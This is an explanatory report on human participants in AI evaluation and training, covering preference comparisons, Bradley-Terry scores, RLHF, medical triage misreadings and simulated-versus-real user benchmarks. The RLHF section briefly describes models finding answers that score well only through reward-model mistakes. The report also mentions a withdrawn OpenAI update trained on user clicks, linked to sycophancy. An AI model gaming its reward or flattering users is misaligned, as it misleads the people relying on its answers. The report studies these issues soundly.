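# Testing and Refining AI Models with Diverse, Vetted Human Participants

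## How people take part in testing and training AI models

Companies that build AI models, and researchers who study them, regularly recruit people to help test and train the models. Some of these people talk to a model, attempt a task with it, or compare its answers with another model's. Others provide judgements that a model learns from. Most of these models are large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write text in reply to a typed message (a prompt). A participant is a person who uses, tests or judges a model in a study. An annotator is a person whose judgements become training data, and the same person can be both.

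Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe a typical session. The participant picks a topic and types a message, which goes to two models at once. The models are labelled only "Model A" and "Model B", and their answers appear side by side. After at least three exchanges, the participant can compare them on five points: which model did the task better, which communicated better, which kept the conversation flowing, which seemed more trustworthy and safe, and which was better overall. "Tie" is always an option. A session takes about 15 minutes and pays £9 an hour, or a little over £2 per session.

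23,404 people in the US and the UK judged 28 models between them. The researchers recruited a planned number of people from each of 22 strata, or subgroups, such as people aged 55 and over. All three researchers work for Prolific, a company that sells access to participants, and they recruited from Prolific's own pool.

Both models receive the same messages so that the participant can compare how they respond to them. If the participant talked to each model separately, and one gave a brief answer while the other gave a long tutorial, the participant would ask different follow-up questions, and by the end the two conversations would have little in common.

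In a pairwise comparison, a person judges which of two answers or models is better. Researchers can turn many comparisons into scores that rank the models, and developers can use them to train a model to write more of the kind of answer that people chose. The same comparison may serve both purposes. On Arena, a public website where anyone can compare two unnamed models, a vote counts towards a leaderboard, and according to Arena's *How It Works* the company also shares some of the feedback with model developers.

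### Scoring models

A single vote carries little information, since people disagree and some of them click carelessly. Given thousands of votes across many pairs of models, researchers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each AI model a score, r, and makes the chance of a win depend only on the gap between two scores:

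P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives one half. If A's score is 0.8 higher, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, so A wins about 1/1.45, or 69%, of the time.

In practice, a computer works backward from the votes to find the scores that would have made those votes most probable. With only two models, if A won 69 of 100 votes, the gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 69/31, which is 0.8. With many models, the scores have to fit all the pairs at once, so they can be used to predict the result even for two models that were never compared directly, based on the opponents they share.

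Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because adding the same amount to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, and Arena's *FAQ* draws that comparison to explain the site's leaderboard, which counts only votes that people cast before they learn the models' names. The basic formula does not account for ties, so studies that allow them use an extended version. It also places all models on a single scale, so it cannot represent a case where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

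### Training a model

The same formula works in training, but there it scores single answers to prompts instead of whole models. A model on a leaderboard has thousands of results, but a given answer is usually compared with another only once, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes. One result is too little for a reliable score, so developers train a reward model, a separate model that learns from many comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer. It can then score answers no person has seen.

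Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method built around this idea. The best-known early account of it for general-purpose chatbots is by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who used it at OpenAI to turn the language model GPT-3 into a model named InstructGPT. It has three steps:

1. Annotators write good answers to a set of prompts, about 13,000 in this case, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
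2. For a larger set of prompts, about 33,000, the model produces several answers each, annotators rank them from best to worst, and the developer trains a reward model on the resulting comparisons.
3. The model answers prompts with no person involved. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its state after step 1, because a model that drifts too far can find answers that score well only through the reward model's mistakes.

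Annotators preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Annotators who had supplied no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their annotators and themselves, and did not present these as human values in general.

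Liu and colleagues still describe the three steps as the standard pipeline in 2026, but they also cover newer variants. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model supplies the preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the prediction of what people would like with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Developers mix these methods. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT's models first on ideal answers "written by humans or existing models", and then with reward signals from several sources, covering correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer.

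### Who supplies the judgements

"Human feedback" can mean a judgment from a physician the developer hired individually, or a click from someone the developer knows almost nothing about. The sources differ in who chooses whom and what the researchers know about each person.

| Source | Who chooses whom | What researchers know about each person |
|---|---|---|
| In-house staff and contractors | The developer hires each person, directly or through an agency | Work record and results on screening tests |
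| Crowd platforms | Researchers post a task and workers pick it up | Past performance on the platform, sometimes a qualifying test |
| Vetted panels | People volunteer, the panel company checks them, and researchers filter the pool | Characteristics such as age, country and language, plus a record of past studies |
| Credentialed experts | Researchers or an agency seek out people with a certain degree, licence or job | Qualifications and usually identity |
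| Public comparison sites | Visitors choose themselves | Very little beyond the prompts and votes |
| Ordinary users of a product | Users decide whether to click | The account and the conversation, though rarely the reason for the click |

Crowd platforms and panels overlap. *PLACES* (2023), a project on generating artificial conversations, used 28 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and accepted only people who had already done well on language tasks. A panel is a standing pool of people with known characteristics. The company that runs it does some of the vetting by checking that participants are real people, are who they say they are, pay attention and have the skills the task needs, but much still depends on the filters a researcher sets. Two studies that recruited through Prolific set different filters. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) had 38 people rate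 how natural the user's side of some test conversations sounded, and accepted only US residents with English as their primary language, at least 100 earlier submissions and a 99% approval rate. *HAL* (2026) had participants chat with two bots side by side and choose the one that felt more human. It required fluent English, a high-school education and only two earlier submissions.

Developers bring in experts when a lay person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Ouyang and colleagues generally told their annotators to skip any item they lacked the expertise to judge, which is sensible but leaves the hardest items unjudged. Developers also use their own specialists. At OpenAI, staff who design the models' behaviour talk to each new model before launch, a practice the company informally calls "vibe checks".

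Researchers don't choose who votes on public comparison sites. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from Arena's first sixteen months. The researchers could tell voters apart only by a scrambled code the site made from each voter's network address. People who voted from both home and work could therefore be counted twice, and colleagues sharing an office connection could be counted as one voter. The data include each prompt's language but not the voter's age, country or occupation.

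Ordinary users give feedback as they use a chatbot, by clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under its answers. When OpenAI tests a new version on a small share of its users, it looks at these clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. In April 2025 it also used the clicks as an additional reward signal in training an update, which it withdrew within days.

### From a few contractors to millions of votes

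Early work relied on small groups. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games before anyone used it on chatbots. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip, which took them three to five seconds. For most tasks, half an hour to five hours of this was enough. The method was appealing because people can recognise a good backflip without being able to write a rule for one. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of comparisons.

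OpenAI screened annotators for InstructGPT and hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues checked whether candidates flagged the same texts as sensitive as the researchers did, whether they ranked answers in a similar order, and how well they replied to delicate prompts. They also asked candidates to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to spot sensitive speech. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement with the researchers and 6 out of 7 for the written replies.

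Of the 19 screened workers who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Filipino and Bangladeshi were the most common nationalities. The screened workers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI hired from the same vendors without the screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77%. The screening still served a purpose, because it selected for sensitivity and for agreement with the researchers. But it also meant that the researchers had picked people who shared their view of a good answer. To limit costs, they had only one person judge each comparison in most cases.

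Other developers took a similar approach. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists education, fluent English and agreement with researchers as the usual criteria, and mentions projects that promoted the best performers to "super raters". According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), agreement among screened annotators could still be low. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document such choices, found no comparable information on OpenAI's annotators for GPT-4 and later work.

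Public comparison of AI models began in the spring of 2023, when university researchers launched Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the site's total at over 3 million votes. By Arena's own figures, the total had passed 82 million by June 2026, with more than 10 million people using the site each month. The research project has since become a business that earns money from the industry whose products it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Arena's paid evaluation service for AI developers and other companies had reached 100 million dollars in annualised revenue.

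Large stratified panels like those described at the start of this section are newer, and the older sources are all still in use. A developer today may use hired annotators, panel participants, public votes and its own users' clicks for the same model.

Developers also test models without recruiting anybody. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a defined scoring method. One example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects. A simulated user is a language model told to play the user in a test conversation. An AI judge is a language model that rates or compares other models' answers in place of a person. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 judges answers to open-ended questions, as a cheaper approximation of human preferences. People and AI judges can work on the same study. Petrova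 and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort their finished conversations by subject and difficulty, but did not use its output in the rankings.

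## How models misread what real users mean

A benchmark question usually contains everything a model needs to answer it, because whoever wrote it has already decided which facts matter. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI tools for emergency triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. In its test cases, the history of the illness alone had a median length of 332 words. Someone who feels ill and opens a chatbot may type seven words, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning".

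Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) use that message in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. They call the distance between such a message and a problem a clinician could work on the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history, and much of the diagnosis happens during this interview. In a 1975 study they cite, doctors reached the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients after only reading the referral letter and taking a history. A test that starts from a finished case history skips the interview.

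So a model can do well on the test and still fail the patient. The patient leaves out a fact because they don't know it matters, and offers an explanation that fits what they have noticed so far. The model answers the most common reading of those few words, often with advice at the top of a long reply and questions at the bottom. A patient who is tired or in pain may stop reading after the advice, which is sensible for food poisoning but may not fit what they have. In a context misreading like this, the answer fits the literal or most common reading of the message, but the user's situation calls for a different answer.

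Models misread context for at least three reasons, which need different remedies. One is missing information. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests from underspecified ones. "A flight to Portland" is ambiguous because there are two well-known Portlands, and a model can detect this from the words alone. An underspecified request is clear but lacks a fact needed to solve the problem. For example, nothing in "throwing up" hints that the user has diabetes. Users rarely know which facts the model needs, and the model can answer confidently by assuming a typical patient without saying so.

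A separate problem arises when the user supplies a mistaken explanation and the model assumes it is right. More questions help only if they explore other explanations. If a user wrongly suspects food poisoning, asking what they ate in the last 24 hours only pursues that theory further.

The remaining cause is input unlike the text the model was trained or tested on, such as misspellings, dialect or sentence fragments. In one of Hua and colleagues' test conversations, a 60-year-old man with stomach pain wrote that he was "foing to drink and sleep", meaning alcohol. An OpenAI model replied that small sips of water were a good idea. The typo may not fully explain the mistake, since "drink" is ambiguous when the topic is nausea. The causes often occur together.

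### The vomiting case

In July 2026, Hua and colleagues sent the food-poisoning message to ChatGPT running GPT-5.5 Instant. The reply listed possible causes and typical symptoms of food poisoning, recommended sips of water and bland food, and then listed emergency signs. It ended with four questions, one of which asked about major medical conditions. A patient who closes the chat after the advice on toast and bananas would miss that question, though one who reads to the end and answers fully may be fine.

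For their experiment, the researchers wrote a longer version in which the patient sends four messages. In the second, the patient says that it started last night, that they can't keep much down, and that they feel thirsty and tired. In the third, they mention a "sugar problem" and say they skipped their "shot" because they aren't eating. In the fourth, they say that their breathing is odd, their belly hurts, and they plan to go to sleep. Together these facts suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone who has too little insulin, which could be fatal if the patient sleeps through it. The first two messages give little reason to suspect ketoacidosis, because thirst and tiredness also fit an ordinary stomach bug.

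Hua and colleagues tested OpenAI's chat-latest, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three answered the opening message with home care advice and warning signs suited to food poisoning or dehydration. One asked no questions, and none asked about long-term illness or regular medication. Once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, all three recognised possible ketoacidosis and urged more urgent care. They had the medical knowledge, and would have received full credit for it on a test that mentioned the diabetes at the start.

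The study has three other cases. A 60-year-old man has upper abdominal pain, which can be a sign of a heart attack. A 25-year-old has chest pain that gets worse when breathing in. A person who thinks they pulled a calf muscle turns out to have one swollen leg after a long ride and to use hormonal contraception, which together suggest a blood clot. The researchers ran each case twice per model, once without special instructions and once with an instruction to ask a few questions about urgency first, correct unsafe plans, recommend a suitable level of care, and write a summary the patient could read to a clinician. This produced 24 conversations with a fixed script.

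The drawback of a fixed script is that the patient reveals the decisive fact at a set point, whether or not the model asks. Hua and colleagues therefore reran the vomiting and calf cases, 12 conversations in all, with a simulated user who answered only what the model asked. The last two rows of the table come from these adaptive runs.

| What the researchers counted | No instruction | Instruction to ask first |
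|---|---|---|
| First reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| First reply asked at least three questions relevant to urgency | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| First reply in the vomiting case asked about long-term illness or medication | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Model corrected an unsafe plan after the patient stated it | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Conversation contained a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
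| Diabetes came up before the scripted disclosure (adaptive) | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| The long ride came up before the scripted disclosure (adaptive) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fall from nine to zero mainly confirms that the models can follow an instruction, because they were told not to give home-care steps until they had asked their questions. The same is true of the summaries. Most of the models without the instruction already asked questions, but in the same message as the advice.

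In the adaptive runs, which are more informative, every model asked a question that brought out the long ride, but none found the diabetes, even with the instruction. This is probably because travel is a standard question about a sore, swollen calf, while diabetes falls outside how the patient framed the problem. If so, telling a model to ask first gets it to ask questions before answering but doesn't correct the wrong framing.

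The wording of the first message also affected the models' responses. When the patient opened with "chest hurt", all three uninstructed models began with emergency warning signs. They responded less urgently to messages that sounded harmless. One suggested a heating pad and ginger tea for the 60-year-old's stomach. The models also made the opposite error. One called his case a medical emergency before it had been told how bad the pain was or exactly where it was.

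This was a very small demonstration, with four English-language cases, one run for each combination, and no real patients. Hua and colleagues did the scoring themselves, without blinding, and did not include a human clinician for comparison or cases that really were harmless. They do not claim that chatbots usually miss emergencies. The models' final recommendations were mostly cautious with or without the instruction.

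### Evidence from people using chatbots

Hua and colleagues cite a far larger randomised study of 1,298 members of the public. Models working alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of the study's medical scenarios, but participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Participants could have left out something the model needed, or failed to recognise the right condition when the model named it. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, attribute most of the drop to incomplete or inaccurate information from lay people.

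The other result Hua and colleagues rely on comes from an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions. In more than half of the emergencies, the chatbot advised care within 24 to 48 hours instead of a trip to the emergency department, an error called undertriage. Mentioning that family or friends had played down the symptoms also shifted the advice in borderline cases (odds ratio 11.7, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6), mostly towards less urgent care. The mistaken judgment of people outside the conversation seems to carry over into the model's advice.

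*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) disputes the undertriage figure. The figure is based on 33 of 64 responses to only four case descriptions, each in 16 variants. The prompts also made the model choose a letter from A to D and told it not to ask clarifying questions. In the paper's own test case, an asthma emergency, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option in only 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could write freely.

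On the four original cases, however, six models undertriaged more often in free text (50% of the time) than with the original format (17%). Every undertriaged free-text answer advised the patient to be seen the same day, which counted as one level below an emergency. Many free-text answers also told patients to seek more urgent care if some further sign was present, which a test with only one message cannot follow up. The "more than half" figure is therefore weak evidence of how often chatbots endanger people. The influence of reassuring friends is harder to dismiss. On the asthma and ketoacidosis prompts behind the original finding, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 variants. Claude Opus did so in 16, and its answers varied most when the prompt included this kind of reassurance.

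The same experiment helps separate the effects of unusual wording from those of missing information. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had 60 case descriptions rewritten in a patient's voice with every fact kept, and a physician checked the result. Accuracy fell from 81.8% to 78.7%. When the rewritten message came with lettered answer options, accuracy rose to 84.4%. A more natural style therefore reduced accuracy very little when all the facts were still there. But a language model wrote the rewrites, and they may have been tidier than what sick people type.

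The models in the 1,298-person study date from 2024. Google researchers have since tested newer models, all from the company's own Gemini family, in three studies with real people. In the largest, by Breda and colleagues, 13,917 Fitbit app users described their symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of a chatbot between June 2025 and April 2026. The basic version, Gemini 2.0 Flash with little more than an instruction to stick to health topics, let the user lead the conversation. The other four drew out more information before settling on possible diagnoses, and their accuracy was on average 27.57% higher.

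"Accuracy" here means that the model's five suggestions included the diagnosis the participant said a clinician had given them. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and some may have misremembered it. The measure also doesn't cover whether people understood the suggestions or acted on them, and some of the loss in the 1,298-person study may have occurred at those steps.

In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied 802 people who were preparing for a doctor's appointment. Some used Gemini 2.5 Flash with a minimal prompt. Others used the same model with a structured prompt, which instructed it to gather the patient's background first and then work through several steps. Among the completed sessions that clinicians reviewed, they judged the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% with the structured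 prompt and 50.6% with the minimal one. Among participants who answered a survey, 73.8% of those given the structured prompt felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those given the minimal one.

The clinicians' ratings and the participants' own ratings did not correlate significantly, so neither can replace the other. In both groups, participants left roughly four in ten conversations unfinished, so a chatbot that leaves its most important question until late will often not get to ask it.

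In the remaining study, 100 patients at a Boston clinic talked to a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro before an urgent-care appointment. The system took a history and summarised it for the patient to correct before it suggested any diagnosis. According to Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Conditions were favourable because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, a physician watched every chat live, and patients needed a computer and had English as their primary language. The study had no comparison group using an ordinary chatbot.

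These results are encouraging for systems that interview the patient. But none of the three studies compares a model working alone with people using the same model, so they cannot show whether the gap from 94.9% to under 34.5% has narrowed. They also used models that are no longer among the strongest.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

The problem extends beyond medicine. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits complete instructions from existing benchmarks, including programming and mathematics tasks, into pieces. In one task, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Given all this at once, a model can work out that 8 melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and the other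 facts follow one message at a time. If the melting comes last, a model that answers before that message would say three hours.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell from 90% with complete instructions to 65% when the instructions came in pieces. The drop appeared even in conversations of only two turns. Each model's best attempts at a task got only slightly worse, but the gap between its best and worst attempts grew a lot, so the models mostly lost reliability rather than ability.

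Laban and colleagues trace this to several behaviors. Models guess at missing details, offer a final solution too soon, and write long answers. They then rely on their earlier attempt, even when a new fact has made it wrong.

A simulated user played the other side of every conversation, and researchers disagree about how this affected the result. Laban and colleagues think they underestimated the problem, since their simulated user always supplied all the facts in the end and never wandered off topic. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points to a bias in the opposite direction, because the simulated user never corrected a model's wrong assumptions, though a real person might have. The paper attributes the lost performance to a mismatch between how users express themselves and how models interpret them, not to a lack of ability. When another step rewrote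 the user's messages to make the intention clear, the models recovered much of that performance. This supports the idea that the models can do the tasks, but it doesn't show that real users would notice and correct the wrong assumptions.

Later work still finds that models do worse in multi-turn conversations. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), leading models did worse when users clarified, rejected or revised a request over several turns than when they got the equivalent request in a single message. In some cases the gap widened as the conversation went on. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 completed 74.7% of opening requests but 68.6% of second follow-ups. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, because the AI judge did not see the evidence the model had gathered for earlier requests.

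A model that scores higher on the opening question can still drop more on the next one. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' threads of medical questions. GPT-5 fell from 75.2 points out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next, while the older GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5's lead shrank from 17.0 points to 8.8.

### Whether stronger models ask the right questions

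Even recent models plan much worse when they have to ask for missing facts. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tested models that had to produce a plan, either with every relevant fact in front of them or after asking for the hidden ones. Each plan was scored by its loss, where lower is better and a value near zero means the model has essentially solved the problem. The models' average losses on their first plans ranged from 0.03 to 0.26 when they had all the facts, and from 0.60 to 0.98 when they had to ask.

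The strongest model tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, asked good questions on easy tasks, where its loss was only 0.18. Over the whole set, though, 58% of its first plans could not be carried out when it had to find the facts itself. For every model, missing facts accounted for more of the loss than difficulty in solving the problem, so the ability to find out what the problem was had not kept up with the ability to solve it.

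*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) shows the same contrast on technical work. With full information, models solved 86–91% of database tasks and 64–88% of software tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask a person for help, the best model solved only 38% of the database tasks and 12% of the software tasks. GPT models rarely asked and started work without noticing that information was missing. The paper also reports that training can improve models' decisions about when to ask.

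Asking more often is only part of the solution. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions on underspecified office tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. But in *LHAW* (2026), which tested models on similar tasks, an AI judge found needless clarification in 38% of the trials in which GPT-5.2 asked anything.

Newer models have the same difficulty. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) with simulated users who left some requirements unsaid. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question 23.0% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 did so 11.8% of the time, and no other model exceeded 5%. Across the whole benchmark, the models asked 609 questions. Only 24% were about something the user had omitted, and more than half were about requirements the user had already stated.

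Models seem able to choose useful questions when a developer makes them interview the user. In two of Breda and colleagues' five versions, the model had to keep the conversation going for several turns but could decide what to ask, and it reached 72% accuracy. Two versions built around the questions doctors learn to ask reached 78%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The adaptive vomiting runs fit less well with this finding, because telling the model to ask questions first did not bring out the diabetes. The two results are compatible if interviews work well for common complaints and less well when the decisive fact lies outside the patient's own explanation, but no study here tests that directly.

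Even a good clarifying question can fail if the user doesn't know the answer. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, an agent reasonably asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and the agent failed every time.

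## What changes when real people replace simulated users

Most of the multi-turn tests in the previous section used simulated users, which are cheap and always available. The test results apply to people only if the simulated users behave enough like people. In 2026, two research groups checked this by recruiting people to play the customer in an existing benchmark for customer-service agents.

The benchmark, τ-bench, has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each task, the simulated user receives written instructions. For example, one customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a clicky one and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, but will exchange only the thermostat if the shop has no suitable keyboard. The agent does not see these instructions. It has the company's rules, and tools for looking up and changing records in a database. The user and agent exchange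 messages until the user is finished. A program then compares the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced, checks that the agent gave any information the user wanted, and marks the run pass or fail.

If real people replace the simulated customers while the agent, tasks and checker stay the same, any difference in the pass rate beyond chance must come from the change in users.

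### An easier customer

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 tasks with 451 US participants from Prolific. Three separate groups each covered every task, which gave 495 conversations. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 models playing the customer, including four whose developers had trained them specifically to imitate users or sound human.

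The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. A developer who relied on that simulator would expect about 22 failures in every 100 conversations, but would get about 36 with real people.

The customers simulated by GPT-4o were wordier and more polite than the human participants. Participants used three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o used a polite word such as "please" or "sorry" in 49% of its messages, compared with about 15% for participants. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. The participant replied "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same information in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order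 number. GPT-4o finished the task in three turns, while the participant needed eight.

People also reacted differently to mistakes. When the agent opened the wrong airline reservation, the human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, apologised and told the agent to add the bags to that reservation anyway. Zhou and colleagues call testing with simulated users "easy mode", because the agent rarely has to draw out a missing fact or deal with an impatient customer.

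The human figure has its own weaknesses. Participants were playing a role and had no real purifier to return. GPT-5 screened their conversations for effort, and the researchers kept only those that passed. In a trial on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If the screening removed confused customers along with careless ones, the agent might score below 63.6% with an unfiltered group.

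### Measuring how lifelike a simulator is

To compare the simulators, Zhou and colleagues built an index from 0 to 100, which is the plain average of six parts. Four describe behaviour: style, the way the customer spreads out information, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each of these averages several measures, such as the share of short messages, and each measure gets a score:

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

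M is the simulator's value and H is the value for people, so a perfect match scores 100. For short messages, GPT-4o's value is 1% and the value for people is 29%, which gives a score of 100 × 2 × 1/30, or about 7. For polite messages, the values are 49% for GPT-4o and 15.3% for people, which gives about 48. The fifth part measures how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match those with people on easier and harder tasks. The last part measures how closely the simulator's answers to a survey about the agent match the participants' answers.

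The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Comparing groups of participants with one another gave 92.7, a realistic upper limit for a simulator. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the much smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1.

The overall score averages six parts, so it can obscure the result a developer needs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 overall, but when it simulated the user, the agent's success rates were as close to those with real people as one group of participants' rates were to another's. A developer who wanted only to estimate the success rate might reasonably choose it over DeepSeek.

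Other checks on simulators have gaps too. In *ToolTurns*, an AI judge gave simulated users an average quality score of 0.851 and the reference dialogues 0.772. According to the paper, these scores don't prove that the simulated users were more human, since the judge's instructions favoured long conversations with many follow-ups. Judges who see one conversation at a time can also miss how uniform simulated users are, because a polite customer seems unrealistic only when all the others are polite too. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) therefore compares whole distributions, using 1,000 real conversations from 16 kinds of chatbot application.

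A simulator can also favour one agent over another. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated user was set up to give one agent more favourable feedback. The bias changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the four sets of checks under test detected it.

### When the customer and the checker disagree

Bringing in people also raised doubts about the automatic check. Participants said the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the runs that the checker marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of the runs that the checker passed. Their ratings of the agent's efficiency and of whether they would use it again were nearly the same for passed and failed runs.

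Zhou and colleagues conclude that a pass or fail does not capture what matters to users. That seems right, but participants can still be wrong about whether the agent did the task. A customer can leave satisfied without noticing that the agent exchanged the wrong item, and in that case the database is better evidence. In other runs, the agent may have found an acceptable solution that the checker didn't recognise, and an earlier audit found faulty tasks and checks in τ-bench. The 70.6% probably includes both kinds of disagreement.

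The researchers had GPT-5.1 judge the same conversations using the same survey, but its ratings differed from the participants'. It rated the agent as more human-like, by 1.11 points on a three-point scale, and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again. It was slightly stricter in judging whether the task had been done.

### Errors in both directions

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examined whether simulated users represent some people better than others. The researchers, from the University of California, Irvine and the AI company Cohere, recruited about 40 people per group in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The US participants described themselves either as White speakers of Standard American English or as Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and came from three age bands. Participants in the other countries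 were all aged 18 to 34. The agent was a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so the success rates don't show how well current agents would perform.

Each participant did four retail tasks from a set of 18. To choose the set, the researchers had GPT-4o play both customer and agent five times on every retail task. They picked three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from zero successes to five, so the simulated success rate on the set was 50%.

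| Who played the customer | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user (GPT-4o) | 50.0% | – |
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

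The 11-point gap between the two US groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was about 8 points among the youngest participants and nearly 19 among those 55 and over, although the oldest group included only 22 AAVE speakers. Because every AAVE speaker in the study was Black and every Standard American English speaker was White, the study cannot separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

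The differences between countries were not statistically significant. With about 160 conversations per country, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference of a few points.

The last column of the table measures how far the simulated results are from the human ones at each level of difficulty:

E = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. Suppose half the conversations involve hard tasks and half easy ones. The agent succeeds on 10% of the hard tasks and 90% of the easy ones with simulated users, and on 30% and 70% with people. The average is 50% in both cases, but E is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20, or 20 percentage points.

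The agent's average success rate with Standard American English speakers was within a point of its rate with the simulated user, yet the calibration error was 11.7. Among US participants as a whole, the agent succeeded on 30.8% of the tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated user. On tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time.

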